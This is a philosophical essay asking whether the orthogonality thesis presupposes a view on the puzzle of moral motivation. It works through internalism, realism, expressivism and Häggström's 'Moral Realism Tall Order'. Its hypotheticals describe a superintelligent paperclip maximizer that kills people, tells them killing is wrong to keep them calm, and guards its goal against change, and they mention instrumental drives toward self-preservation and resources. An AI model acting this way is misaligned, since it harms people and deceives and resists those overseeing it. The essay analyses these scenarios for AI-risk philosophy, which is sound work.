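# Which answer to the puzzle of moral motivation the orthogonality thesis presupposes

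## The puzzle about moral judgement, and the claim that any intelligence can have any goal

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the thesis and gave it its usual wording in 2012, and it has since served as a premise in many arguments that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could be dangerous. If the thesis is true, we cannot infer from a machine's high intelligence that it will behave well.

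The puzzle of moral motivation is older than the orthogonality thesis and belongs to metaethics, the branch of philosophy that asks what moral judgements are and whether anything makes them true. People who conclude that they ought to do something usually feel some pull towards doing it. This is hard to explain if a moral conclusion is a belief like any other, since most beliefs leave people free to care or not. The puzzle bears on a simple objection to the orthogonality thesis, which is that a sufficiently intelligent machine would find out what is right, and finding out would move it to act rightly. Whether the objection works depends on what a moral judgement is and how it connects with motivation, and philosophers disagree about both.

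### Three claims that seem inconsistent

Michael Smith gave the puzzle its best-known form in his book *The Moral Problem* (1994). He set out three propositions, which Smith (2023), in *The Refined Moral Problem*, restates with only small changes of wording. Slightly simplified, they are:

1. Cognitivism: someone who judges that it is right for her to do something expresses a belief about an objective matter of fact.
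2. Judgement internalism: if someone judges that it is right to do something then, other things being equal, she is motivated to do it.
3. The Humean theory of motivation: an agent is motivated to act just in case she has a suitable desire and a belief about how to satisfy it, and the desire and the belief are "distinct existences", in David Hume's phrase.

Cognitivism is the view that moral judgements are beliefs, which can be true or false. Smith's version adds that they are objective, meaning that if two people act in the same way in the same circumstances, either both act rightly or both act wrongly.

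Each claim has some support. People use moral sentences much as they use statements of fact. They negate them, put them after "if", and defend them with better or worse reasons. In favour of judgement internalism, *Recent Work on Motivational Internalism* (Björklund, Björnsson and colleagues) observes that we tend to doubt the sincerity of someone who calls eating meat wrong but shows no inclination to avoid it. Motivation also tends to change when people change their minds. A woman who decides that helping a stranger matters more than keeping a promise will ordinarily stop feeling moved to keep the promise. For the Humean theory, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) gives the example of a person who believes that an antibiotic will cure an infection. She will take the drug if she also wants to be cured, but the belief alone does not motivate her. Beliefs also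 differ from desires in that a belief is defective to the extent that it fails to match the facts, whereas a desire for food is not defective just because the cupboard is empty.

Together, these claims seem inconsistent. Smith set out the derivation some years before the book, in his part of the symposium *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), with Lewis and Johnston. Suppose that Anna judges it right to give money to famine relief. Cognitivism implies that her judgement is a belief. Judgement internalism implies that she cannot have that belief without being at least somewhat motivated to give. The Humean theory implies that being motivated involves having a desire. So Anna cannot have this belief without a certain desire. But the Humean theory also treats belief and desire as distinct, so it should always be possible to have one without the other. Either one of the claims is false, or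 one of them does not mean quite what it seems to.

Strandberg (2024), in *Smith on the Practicality and Objectivity of Moral Judgments*, examines a possible loophole in the last step. Perhaps people call a belief a "moral judgement" only when a matching desire accompanies it. The necessary connection would then come from the label, just as nobody counts as a husband without a spouse, although the two are separate people and either could have existed without the other. On this reading all three claims are compatible. Strandberg doubts that the loophole helps Smith, who came to think that moral judgements are sure to motivate people only if they are rational. The content of the judgement has to explain why rationality makes the difference, because a convention about labels would not.

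Smith treats the standard theories in metaethics as different responses to the clash, and Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, still calls it the central organizing problem of the field. Seven responses, with what each gives up or reinterprets, are:

- Expressivism gives up cognitivism: a moral judgement expresses an attitude, such as disapproval, and not a belief.
- Externalism gives up judgement internalism: moral judgement and motivation usually go together, but only contingently.
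- Error theory can keep all three claims as an account of moral concepts, and gives up the assumption that some moral judgements are true.
- Philippa Foot's view of morality as a system of hypothetical imperatives gives up judgement internalism, along with the idea that morality gives reasons to people who do not share its ends.
- Rationalist internalism, which is Smith's own solution, reinterprets judgement internalism as a claim about people who are practically rational.
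- Constitutivism reinterprets the objective facts in cognitivism as facts about what anyone must accept in order to be an agent at all.
- Anti-Humeanism gives up the Humean theory: a moral belief can motivate without help from a separate, pre-existing desire.

### Who has to be moved

Philosophers use "internalism" for several different claims, and only some of them threaten the orthogonality thesis. The plain form of judgement internalism says that anyone who sincerely judges an act right is necessarily at least somewhat motivated to do it. On this view, a man who sincerely judges that he should return a lost wallet must feel some inclination to return it, even if he keeps the money out of greed.

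This claim looks too strong if it allows no exceptions. People who are exhausted, ill, apathetic or in despair can see clearly what is good and have no will to pursue it. Smith therefore restated his proposition in the book to say that someone who judges an act right is either motivated to do it or, as Strandberg quotes him, "practically irrational". This is conditional internalism, which restricts the connection between judgement and motivation to agents who meet some condition. It allows that a severely depressed woman can judge that she ought to visit her sick brother and have no motivation to do so, as long as her depression counts as a failure of practical rationality.

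Universal internalism is the claim that moral facts necessarily motivate every agent who understands them. On this view, an alien that understood that cruelty is wrong would be motivated to avoid it, whatever the alien had wanted before. J. L. Mackie, a critic of objective values, attributed an extreme version to Plato, whose philosopher-kings can safely hold unchecked power because knowing the Good is enough to make them pursue it against any contrary inclination. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, apparently all contemporary philosophers reject the idea that moral motivation ordinarily overrides all other motivation. *Orthogonality Thesis*, an article by the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and others, calls the claim that moral facts motivate every agent "universalist moral internalism", and notes that modern philosophers do not usually mean this by "internalism".

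Smith's puzzle concerns people who make moral judgements, but a threat to the orthogonality thesis has to concern every intelligent agent. A chess program satisfies judgement internalism trivially, because it makes no moral judgements that could fail to move it. To argue from judgement internalism that intelligent machines will behave well, one must add the premise that enough intelligence guarantees sincere moral judgement. If the internalism is conditional, the argument also needs the premise that enough intelligence guarantees practical rationality in the required sense. Even then, the machine would be only somewhat motivated to do what it judges right, and it could still act on a strong desire for something else.

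### What the orthogonality thesis claims

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, pictures intelligence and final goals as two axes of a graph, on which each point is a logically possible agent. An AI's only fundamental goal might be to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or to calculate digits of pi forever. He repeats "more or less" in his wording because he allows for some qualifications. A very unintelligent system may lack the memory for very complex motivations. Motivations may also need to be integrated with an agent's decision-making for the agent to really have them, which takes processing power. Finally, a mind that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

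Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly instrumental rationality, which is skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to given ends. He illustrates this with Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it falls on a Tuesday. This man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit thinks such a preference is irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that, because the man could still plan superbly, and planning is the ability that matters for predicting what a powerful system will do. A philosopher who says that no truly *rational* being would want only paperclips may therefore be right without contradicting Bostrom. To contradict him, she would have to show that the odd goal makes the agent worse at getting what it wants.

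People defend stronger and weaker forms of the orthogonality thesis, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another. The possibility form, which Yudkowsky calls the weak form, is only that for any given goal, at least one possible design for an intelligent agent would pursue it. A single design that cannot pursue some goals would therefore not refute it. For example, the theoretical agent AIXI-tl can only pursue goals about its own sensory data, such as a reward signal, but other designs might pursue other goals.

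Even this form needs to be narrowed. Armstrong, who defends the thesis in *General Purpose Intelligence*, concedes that it is false "taken literally". Some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as wanting to be much less efficient, and an agent with that goal could hardly have become intelligent. Other goals are too unwieldy to use. An agent cannot function if a description of its goal fills five planets, or if it needs twenty years to check what the goal is. Armstrong also drops the idea that intelligence and goals vary *freely*, because it is hard to say what free variation would be. His restricted thesis is that "high-intelligence agents can exist having more or less any final goals", provided that the goals are of feasible complexity and do not refer intrinsically to the agent's intelligence. For agents that people could actually build, he argues for the even weaker claim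 that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on what their goals could be.

The no-extra-difficulty form, which Yudkowsky calls the strong form, is the stronger claim that an agent with a strange goal is no harder to make than the goal is to pursue. He asks us to imagine aliens who pay a million dollars for every paperclip. People would have no special trouble working out how to make a great many paperclips, so he argues that an agent that simply wants paperclips shouldn't either. It need not be "twisted or complicated or inefficient". The claim would be false, he says, if a paperclip-maker could keep its goal only by having a blind spot that stopped it from noticing how pointless paperclips are, and if that blind spot limited its intelligence, even though such an agent might still exist.

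The large number of possible minds does little to establish this stronger claim. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, a fuller version of the same article, concedes that the argument from numbers also applies to minds that think 2 + 2 = 5, which might be weak or have other defects. It also reports that the AI researcher Paul Christiano gives significant probability to the idea that only some goals can remain stable in powerful systems that reflect on themselves. His doubt doesn't support the expectation that machines will become moral, because he thinks human values are less likely to remain stable than the goal of making paperclips.

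The likelihood form is the claim that we can infer little about the goals of the AIs people will build from how intelligent they are. It does not follow from the other two forms. Paperclip-makers could be possible, and even simple to design, while nearly every real system had humane goals because its makers selected for them. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) raises an objection that is best read as aimed at the likelihood form. It calls paperclip scenarios "highly unrealistic", arguing that intelligence evolved to help organisms survive and flourish, so what they learn already depends on what they value. That may be a reason to expect certain goals in minds with a similar history, but it does not show that a mind with a different history is impossible.

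The meanings of "weak" and "strong" vary across the literature. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) defines the strong thesis as the claim that intelligence and goals are compatible in any given environment, and the weak thesis as the claim that they are compatible in some environment. A counterexample to this strong thesis may not refute Yudkowsky's strong form.

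### What it would take to presuppose an answer

A thesis presupposes a view if the thesis can be true only if the view is true. A view can support a thesis without being presupposed by it. For example, the fact that a bridge is steel supports the claim that it will carry a lorry, but a stone bridge might carry one too. Bostrom says that the Humean theory supports his thesis in this way, but that the thesis does not need it.

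We can show that the orthogonality thesis does not presuppose expressivism, for example, by describing a coherent case in which the thesis is true and expressivism is false. If the thesis can be true under each of two theories that contradict each other, it presupposes neither. But universal internalism and the claim that high intelligence guarantees a full understanding of moral facts together imply that no superintelligence could be indifferent to those facts. The thesis therefore presupposes that this combination is false, though it could be false in many ways.

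Each theory can be tested on a variant of Bostrom's paperclip example. In the usual story, as Häggström (2021) tells it in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, an AI with the goal of maximizing paperclip production becomes superintelligent and turns the entire world, including people, into paperclips. The paperclip system is a superintelligence of this kind that also says "killing people is wrong", but kills them anyway. It is not misinformed about anything that bears on paperclips, and it can predict what people will say about right and wrong as well as anything else.

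In the example, making paperclips must really be the machine's final goal. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't recognise that preserving ecosystems is a better goal and switch to it. Häggström replied that a machine that did so would never have had paperclips as its final goal. Its goal would have been to make paperclips until it found a better goal. This reply clarifies what the example means, but a definition can't establish whether any machine fits it.

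So we should ask of each theory whether the paperclip system could exist, and what its statement "killing people is wrong" expresses. The statement might express a true belief that the system holds but does not care about. It might report what people call "wrong", as when an unrepentant criminal uses the word to get a lighter sentence. Or the system might have no view on whether killing is wrong, and make the statement because it keeps people calm while the factories are being built.

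A philosopher who will not call anything a moral judgement unless it motivates will deny that the system makes one, but she can agree that the system could exist, with its plans and power unchanged. A different claim is that the system cannot really understand what "wrong" means unless it is moved. Anyone who makes this claim needs to explain what the system would fail to grasp. If the failure does not impair its prediction or planning, Bostrom can accept the point and keep his thesis. If it makes the system a worse planner, the no-extra-difficulty form of the thesis faces a problem, and if no superintelligence could have such a gap in understanding, so does the possibility form.

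## The argument that a superintelligence would have to be moral

The objection that an intelligent enough machine would find out what is right, and would then do it, has several steps, and people who raise it often state only one or two of them. Written out in full, the argument from moral knowledge is:

1. There are moral truths, and they do not depend on what anyone thinks or wants.
2. Intelligent agents can find out what these truths are.
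3. A superintelligence would in fact find them out.
4. Any agent that knows a moral truth is necessarily motivated to act on it.
5. This motivation outweighs every rival motivation that the agent has.

Therefore, a superintelligence would act morally.

The argument is valid, meaning that the conclusion must be true if all the premises are. Suppose a superintelligence could turn a city into paperclips, and that doing so would be wrong. By premise 3, it knows this. By premise 4, it has some motivation to leave the city alone, and by premise 5, that motivation is stronger than its desire for paperclips. So it leaves the city alone, and the same reasoning applies to every other choice it faces. Premise 3 already implies the first two, because nobody can find out a truth that doesn't exist or is impossible to discover. Listing all three separately is still useful, since people doubt them for different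 reasons.

If any one of the premises is false, the argument does not rule out the paperclip system. If there are no moral truths, the system has none to discover, and its failure to conclude that killing people is wrong would not show a lack of intelligence. Häggström compares that conclusion to the proposition that the moon is made of green cheese, which a more intelligent agent is less likely to accept because intelligence includes the ability to avoid false beliefs. If there are moral truths but no way to discover them, they are like the exact number of birds that flew over Rome on the day Caesar died, which no amount of intelligence will recover.

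Premise 3 could be false even if premise 2 is true. The paperclip system needs to know what people *believe* about right and wrong to help predict their behaviour, but it may not need to know whether those beliefs are correct. The philosopher Peter Railton, whose view Dung discusses in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral*, offers one reason to expect it to learn the moral truth anyway. Railton suggests that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to ethically relevant features of a situation depend on each other, and he cites the cognitive deficits of psychopaths in support. If he is right, it might be hard to remove a machine's moral abilities without damaging its general problem-solving. Dung replies that such a machine might answer ethical questions very well and write good ethics papers, yet have no motive to act on what it wrote. That reply works if "responding" to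 ethical features only means recognising them. If it also means being moved by them, Railton's hypothesis would count against the no-extra-difficulty form of the orthogonality thesis, and only evidence about how minds learn could settle the matter.

Without premise 4, the paperclip system could know that killing is wrong and not care, much as a tourist can know the local dress code and not care about it. Without premise 5, it could care only a little. It might prefer, other things being equal, to get its iron from sources other than human bodies, but still use human bodies once those ran out.

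Rejecting a premise removes the guarantee that a superintelligence would be moral, but such a system might still behave well if its designers gave it good goals. The argument refutes the possibility form of the orthogonality thesis only if its premises hold for every superintelligence that could exist. If they hold only for most of the systems that people are likely to build, the argument bears only on the likelihood form.

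### The "Moral Realism Tall Order"

*Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (Häggström, 2019) discusses moral realism as one of four possible weaknesses in the usual theory of what a superintelligent AI would want. The theory combines the orthogonality thesis with the instrumental convergence thesis, the claim that AIs with very different final goals would adopt similar intermediate ones, such as staying in existence and acquiring resources. The other three possible weaknesses are goals that refer to themselves, Max Tegmark's objection from physics, and the messiness of human motivation. Häggström judged the criticisms "far from conclusive", but thought they called for some caution about the theory's predictions.

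He returned to the subject in 2021, in a reply to the philosophers Müller and Cannon, who hold that the standard argument for AI risk uses "intelligence" in two different senses. His example is an AI whose only goal is to win at the board game Go. Suppose we tell this machine that killing all humans is bad, meaning that it leads to more violations of the Ten Commandments. The machine could easily work out that this is true and still go ahead with its plan, since it cares about winning at Go and not about the Ten Commandments. The same holds if we define "bad" as reducing the world's total of pleasure minus suffering, because the machine can check whether an act is bad in either sense without having any reason to care about the result.

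Häggström thinks that the most promising way out is for there to be an objectively true morality, but that a superintelligent AI would be sure to act morally only if three things were all true. He calls their combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". First, moral realism must be true. Second, any sufficiently intelligent agent must be able to learn the true morality, which he calls "moral cognitivism". Third, any sufficiently intelligent agent that knows the true morality must be compelled to act on it, which he calls "moral internalism".

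Häggström's use of "cognitivism" differs from the usual one, which leaves open whether anyone can find out which moral beliefs are true. An error theorist is a cognitivist who thinks there are no moral truths to learn. A philosopher could also hold that moral judgements are beliefs, that some are true, and that we will never know which. Häggström's second condition corresponds to premise 2 and, because it covers *any* sufficiently intelligent agent, to much of premise 3.

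His "internalism" is also much stronger than judgement internalism. It covers every agent that is intelligent enough, and it requires the agent to act morally, not merely to feel some inclination to, so it amounts to premises 4 and 5 together. Someone can therefore accept judgement internalism without accepting what the argument requires. Dung, who restates the argument with judgement internalism, points out that many internalists accept only a conditional version, and that many internalist views allow other motives to defeat the moral one, either of which is enough to stop the argument. Dung then grants the unconditional version for the sake of argument, and replies that it restricts what we can call a moral judgement, not what a machine can do.

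If the Tall Order is true, it defeats the usual explanation of why an AI would keep its goal. In Häggström's version of that explanation, a paperclip-maximizing AI considers whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. Since it hasn't changed its goal yet, it judges both goals by how many paperclips they would lead to. Keeping its current goal will usually lead to more, so it does. But if knowledge of the true morality compels every intelligent agent, the AI will stop using this criterion once it has learned what is right. Häggström admits that his answer to Lindenfors, that an AI which switched to preserving ecosystems never had paperclips as its final goal, has "a bit of circularity to it". The answer assumes that a superintelligence can have a stable final goal of that kind, and the Tall Order implies that it can't, unless the goal happens to be the moral one. So the explanation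 describes what we should expect if the argument from moral knowledge fails, but doesn't refute that argument.

### Where a machine's goals might settle

Häggström also describes the disagreement more generally, using an idea he credits to comments from Armstrong. An AI's final goal may change over time, so we can picture it as a path through the space of all possible goals. Some paths settle at a point, and the dispute is about how many of these convergence points there are.

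The orthogonality thesis suggests that most points in the space are possible convergence points. An AI could settle on paperclips, digits of pi or human happiness as its goal. If the Tall Order is true, the only convergence point is the goal that the true morality prescribes, and every superintelligence ends up there wherever it starts. Häggström adds that there might be several if morality leaves some choices open, one for each way of making those choices. The paths might also never settle, in which case there are no convergence points.

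Between these extremes, there might be a limited number of goals that a superintelligence could settle on. Designers would have less freedom than the orthogonality thesis suggests, but more than under the Tall Order. Their main task would be to work out which of these goals lead to good outcomes, and to start the AI in a state from which it would move towards one of them. This intermediate view doesn't require moral realism. The available goals might be the ones that remain stable when a powerful system reflects on itself, and they might all be bad for people.

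A change of goal would not show that an AI had discovered a moral truth, either. In another of Häggström's examples, a more powerful AI captures the paperclip maximizer and orders it to make ecosystem preservation its goal. If the maximizer refuses, the captor will destroy it and every paperclip the captor can find. If it obeys, the captor will build and maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips, the size of the Swedish mountain Kebnekaise. The maximizer rewrites its goal because doing so leads to the most paperclips, though from the outside the change might look like a moral conversion.

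Even if a superintelligence were guaranteed to be moral, people might not survive. Häggström recalls a passage in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) that supposes hedonistic utilitarianism, the view that we ought to maximize pleasure minus suffering, is objectively true. A moral superintelligence would then have strong reasons to turn as much matter as it could into "hedonium", whatever arrangement of matter produces the most pleasure per kilogram and second. Human brains are far from that arrangement, so it would kill us all. If instead the theory were true but did not compel machines to follow it, people could choose which values to build in, and would have to decide between what is best for them and what is best overall. Bostrom suggests a compromise in which we keep the Milky Way for ourselves and let the rest of the accessible universe become hedonium. Dung comments that if extinction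 of this kind really were morally good, we probably ought not to resist it. This may be right, but most people who hope that a superintelligent AI will be wise enough to be safe do not have this outcome in mind.

Häggström is sceptical of the Tall Order but gives it a probability above zero. He concludes that this possibility makes a catastrophe less likely without ruling one out. For illustration, suppose the risk is 10% if the Tall Order is false and zero if it is true. Someone who gives the Tall Order a 20% chance of being true should then put the risk at 8%. The reduction is smaller if the true morality might not favour human survival.

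### From moral realism alone

Some people argue more directly from moral realism to the falsity of the orthogonality thesis. The online forum post *If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false* does so in six steps. It assumes moral realism and claims that more intelligent agents tend to have more true beliefs, and hence more true moral beliefs. It also claims that moral beliefs constrain final goals, because believing that something is wrong is "a very good reason and motivator" for not doing it. It concludes that superintelligent agents will probably have true moral beliefs and final goals that fit them, so they are likely to be moral.

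The title mentions only realism, but the argument also depends on a connection between belief and motivation. According to a footnote, a strong externalist could reject this step. The six steps also omit the last premise of the argument from moral knowledge, that moral motivation outweighs other motivations. According to the same footnote, other motivations could in principle outweigh the moral one, so even a perfectly rational agent might not be moral. The fifth step therefore does not follow from the fourth. For example, an AI could have a slight aversion to killing but a stronger final goal that requires it.

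The phrase "reason and motivator" also conflates reasons with motivation. A smoker may have an excellent reason to stop even if he has no motivation to. A realist can say that the paperclip system has a decisive reason not to kill people but is unmoved by it. One commenter on the post distinguishes three things that the argument treats as nearly the same: believing that there is an objectively privileged system in which an act is wrong, believing that the act is wrong, and not doing it. Another points out that any tendency for intelligence to lead to moral behavior may be weak. Perhaps an AI of unlimited intelligence would find the moral truth and follow it, but an AI just intelligent enough to disempower humanity could fall far short of that.

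The post's target is narrower than its title implies. It argues against Armstrong's claim that intelligence constrains final goals extremely little, and against Yudkowsky's strong form of the thesis, but it accepts that the argument does not work against the weak form. Because it concludes that superintelligent agents are *likely* to be moral, it bears most directly on the likelihood form.

A second argument from realism appeals to general reasoning ability. An AI that could take over the world would have to be good at reasoning about many subjects, including those, like mathematics, that it cannot settle by observation. It would be strange if this ability did not extend to morality. The AI would therefore realise that pleasure is worth pursuing and paperclips are not, and would start to pursue pleasure.

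The final step of the argument assumes, without stating it, that an agent who realises something is worth pursuing will pursue it. This is premise 4 again. A defender may answer that a fully rational agent would take this step, but the argument then needs the additional claim that a superintelligence would be rational in this sense. Parfit's man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays already knows how much it will hurt, so more information or faster reasoning would not obviously change his preferences.

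### How many philosophers accept the premises

Moral realism and internalism both have many defenders. According to Dung, 65.35% of the metaethicists in the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 25.88% anti-realism. They were more evenly divided on moral motivation, with 41.18% for internalism and 44.80% for externalism.

PhilPapers' *Survey Results* gives the figures for all 1,785 respondents, most of whom do not specialise in metaethics:

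| Question | Answer | Accept or lean towards | Number answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaethics | Moral realism | 62.07% | 1,719 |
| | Moral anti-realism | 26.12% | |
| Moral judgement | Cognitivism | 69.25% | 1,636 |
| | Non-cognitivism | 20.72% | |
| Moral motivation | Internalism | 41.01% | 1,429 |
| | Externalism | 39.33% | |

On moral motivation, 356 respondents skipped the question or said they were not familiar enough with it. In the departments that PhilPapers used for comparison over time, support for internalism fell from 34.91% in 2009 to 29.63% in 2020, while support for externalism rose from 29.75% to 33.18%.

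The percentages of metaethicists who accept realism and internalism are not enough to work out how many accept both. Suppose that 100 metaethicists answer both questions, and that 65 are realists and 41 are internalists. At least 6 must be both, because 65 and 41 add up to 106, and as many as 41 could be both, if every internalist is also a realist. Multiplying the two percentages gives about 27%, but this estimate is correct only if realists are exactly as likely as everyone else to be internalists.

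The views are not independent. PhilPapers' *Highest linear correlations*, which covers the 931 philosophers in the main group for the 2009 survey, shows that externalism has a correlation of 0.194 with moral realism and 0.174 with cognitivism. These correlations are weak, but they suggest that fewer philosophers accept both realism and internalism than multiplication implies. Smith's puzzle gives cognitivists a reason to doubt judgement internalism, so we should expect this pattern.

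Even with an exact count of those who accept both views, we would not know how many philosophers accept the argument from moral knowledge. The survey question offered "internalism" and "externalism" without distinguishing the plain, conditional and universal forms, so many of the 41% may reject premise 4. The high figure for cognitivism does not support Häggström's condition of the same name, and Dung notes that the survey did not cover moral scepticism. Philosophers who do not accept the argument would not all accept the orthogonality thesis either. Someone could reject the thesis without any view about morality, for example by holding that the only stable final goals are ones that help an agent survive and gain power.

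### Where the seven positions depart from the argument

The table below shows which premise a standard version of each position rejects. It is only a guide, because most of the positions have several versions and the last three depend on details it omits.

| Position | Premise rejected | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Expressivism | 1, as the argument intends it | Moral judgements express attitudes and do not describe independent facts |
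| Externalism | 4 | An agent can know what is right and not care |
| Error theory | 1 | No moral judgements are true |
| Hypothetical imperatives | 4 | Morality gives reasons only to those who share its ends |
| Rationalist internalism | 4, unless every superintelligence is practically rational | Moral judgement reliably motivates only rational agents |
| Constitutivism | Possibly none | If being an agent involves accepting moral norms, a superintelligent agent must accept them too |
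| Anti-Humeanism | 5, and in weaker versions also 4 | Moral beliefs can motivate without a separate desire, but they may not always do so, or may not prevail |

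## Expressivism: moral judgements as attitudes

According to expressivists, to judge that stealing is wrong is to have an attitude towards stealing, such as disapproval, rather than a belief about it. Someone who says "stealing is wrong" expresses that attitude. Expressivists are also called non-cognitivists because they deny that moral judgements are beliefs.

Expressivism removes the inconsistency in Smith's puzzle. Someone who disapproves of stealing is already at least somewhat against doing it, so it is no surprise that moral judgements motivate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a sincere moral judgement on this view expresses a motivating state that the speaker already has. Expressivism is compatible with the Humean theory because it classes moral judgements with desires rather than beliefs, so it doesn't need to explain how a belief could motivate without a desire.

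### Attitudes and plans

In *An Ethical Dialogue*, the philosopher Simon Blackburn presents an argument between a realist, an expressivist and a "quasi-realist". The realist thinks we know moral truths by reason, as we know mathematical ones. The expressivist replies with the example of a man who makes his living by tricking people into handing over their bank accounts. We can't make sense of someone who insists that 7 + 5 is 13, but we can understand the scammer. He knows what he wants and may be very skilful at getting it, but he lacks honesty and a conscience, so it is "his heart that is wrong, not his head". An expressivist can describe the paperclip system in the same way, although its aim is stranger and its skill much greater.

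Allan Gibbard (2007), in *Thinking How to Live with Each Other*, compares moral judgements to plans. Thinking about what I ought to do is, roughly, thinking about what to do, and reaching a conclusion means forming a plan or ruling some out. Judging an act morally wrong, rather than silly or imprudent, means thinking that it warrants guilt in the person who does it and resentment in others. Gibbard treats a judgement about whether a situation warrants a feeling as something like a plan for when to have that feeling. Suppose you take a piece of cake I was hoping to have, and I feel a flash of resentment. If I then reflect that you had as much right to it as I did, the resentment may fade. I did not choose to stop feeling it, but my judgement guided the feeling much as a plan guides an action.

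Gibbard adds that we can feel a guilt-tinged aversion to something we are only thinking of doing. To judge that it would be wrong for me to lie is partly to plan to feel this aversion to lying, and so to be against doing it. He leaves open whether someone with this plan must also plan, all things considered, not to lie. His account therefore explains why moral judgements motivate us without implying that moral motives always outweigh other motives.

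### How expressivists can talk about moral truth

Early expressivists accepted that there are no moral truths. Bex-Priestley (2018) quotes A. J. Ayer's 1936 claim that "stealing is wrong" expresses nothing that could be true or false. This is hard to reconcile with how people talk, since we call moral claims true, argue about them, and think we could be mistaken. Blackburn's quasi-realism starts from attitudes, as Ayer did, but tries to explain why we are entitled to talk in these ways.

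Truth is the easiest part of moral talk for an expressivist to explain. Blackburn told Dall'Agnol (2002), in *Quasi-Realism in Moral Philosophy*, that he can use a deflationary theory of truth, on which calling a claim true adds nothing to making the claim. If "stealing is wrong" expresses opposition to stealing, then "it is true that stealing is wrong" expresses the same opposition. He treats knowledge in a similar way. He says he *knows* that we shouldn't be unkind to children, because he can't envisage any consideration that would change his mind, but only *believes* that there should be a minimum wage, because an economist might persuade him otherwise. He still needs some difference between describing the world and expressing an attitude, or expressivism would have no distinctive claim. So he keeps a more substantial idea of representation, on which "there is a table in this room" represents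 how things are and "stealing is wrong" does not.

It is harder to explain how wrongness could be independent of what anyone thinks. Expressivism does not imply that killing would stop being wrong if everybody stopped disapproving of it, because the attitude a judgement expresses is different from the reasons for the judgement. A man who disapproves of cruelty usually does so because of the victim's pain, not because of his own disapproval. He can imagine a world in which everyone, including himself, has come to enjoy cruelty, and he can disapprove *now* of what happens there. "Cruelty would be wrong even if we all approved of it" expresses this disapproval. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Moral Anti-Realism* includes a similar sentence, about stealing, among those that quasi-realists may regard as legitimate.

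An expressivist can therefore say that it would be wrong to kill people even if no machine cared. This moral claim expresses her opposition to killing in cases where no machine opposes it. Sun (2022), in *Why Quasi-Realism cannot Accommodate Moral Mind-Independence*, rejects this way of recovering independence. A realist may also object that this account only describes what expressivists will say about such cases and provides no independent fact to make their claim true. This dispute matters less for the orthogonality thesis than for metaethics, however, because a quasi-realist doesn't claim that the independence of wrongness lets it motivate a machine that lacks the relevant attitudes.

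The best-known objection to expressivism is the Frege-Geach problem, which Peter Geach raised in 1965, drawing on the logician Gottlob Frege. "Lying is wrong" may express disapproval of lying, but someone who has no objection to lying can still accept that *if* lying is wrong, breaking promises is wrong too. The words "lying is wrong" do not seem to express disapproval after "if", yet they must mean the same there as they do alone, or we could not combine the two sentences to infer that breaking promises is wrong. The main reply is that the conditional expresses a view about which attitudes go together. Blackburn's example is a politician who thinks he must not lie but may break his promises. Anyone who accepts the conditional and condemns lying, but not promise-breaking, has attitudes that clash. Gibbard explains the clash by saying that no complete plan for living, combined with a complete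 way the world might be, would fit all of these attitudes. Whether this amounts to *logical* inconsistency is still in dispute. Kurth, who defends Gibbard on other matters, thinks there is good reason to doubt that expressivists have solved the problem (*Expressivism and Innocent Mistakes*, 2014).

### The ideally coherent Caligula

Gibbard's most useful example for the orthogonality thesis is an imaginary version of the Roman emperor Caligula who aims to make others suffer. He is ideally coherent, in that he knows all the relevant facts, makes no logical mistakes, and has plans that fit together perfectly. The question is whether anything is wrong with his thinking.

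Coherence is more demanding than it may sound. Gibbard gives the example of having to play Russian roulette with a six-chambered pistol, with the option of paying to have a bullet removed. Most people would pay less to remove one of four bullets than to remove the only bullet, but orthodox decision theory says they should pay more. Playing with four bullets gives you the same chance of survival as playing with three and then, if you survive, playing again with two. Paying to remove one of the four is therefore equivalent to paying to remove both bullets in the second round, which is surely worth more than removing just one. Gibbard finds this argument convincing, though he says that experts disagree about it.

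The ideally coherent Caligula would not make this mistake. But the argument shows only how to pursue survival consistently, not that anyone should want to survive. In classical decision theory, an agent with consistent policies acts as if it were maximizing expected value on some scale, which could be the amount of pleasure in the world, the amount of suffering, or the number of paperclips. Gibbard says his own metaethics "leaves room for any coherent answer whatever" to questions of right and wrong.

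We might still want to say that Caligula is mistaken. Sharon Street, whose theory makes reasons depend on an agent's attitudes, concedes that he is not. Kurth thinks Gibbard can say more, and makes the case with a similar character from Daskal's *Plan-Based Expressivism and Innocent Mistakes* (2009). Mortis is a psychopath who prefers to murder, and who trusts only the advice of an idealized version of himself that is equally fond of murder. If we plan for the situation of being Mortis, using his preferences and his choice of adviser, we seem to get the answer "murder" however often we reconsider. Daskal concludes that Gibbard can't explain why Mortis is mistaken.

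Kurth replies that we can assess the planner as well as his plans. For Gibbard, a trustworthy judge must have a normal mental constitution as well as being well informed and dispassionate. We are confident that murder is wrong, so we have reason to distrust anyone whose constitution leads him to the opposite conclusion, and we may give his judgements no weight. Kurth admits that Mortis would not accept this explanation. When we call him mistaken, we judge from our own point of view.

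This may be all the objectivity that morality needs, but it gives no reason to think that becoming more intelligent would reform Caligula. He would get better at making people suffer, but he would not discover an error in his arithmetic or a fact about pain that he had missed. Knowing that an agent is "mistaken" in Kurth's sense does not let us predict what it would conclude if it thought for longer.

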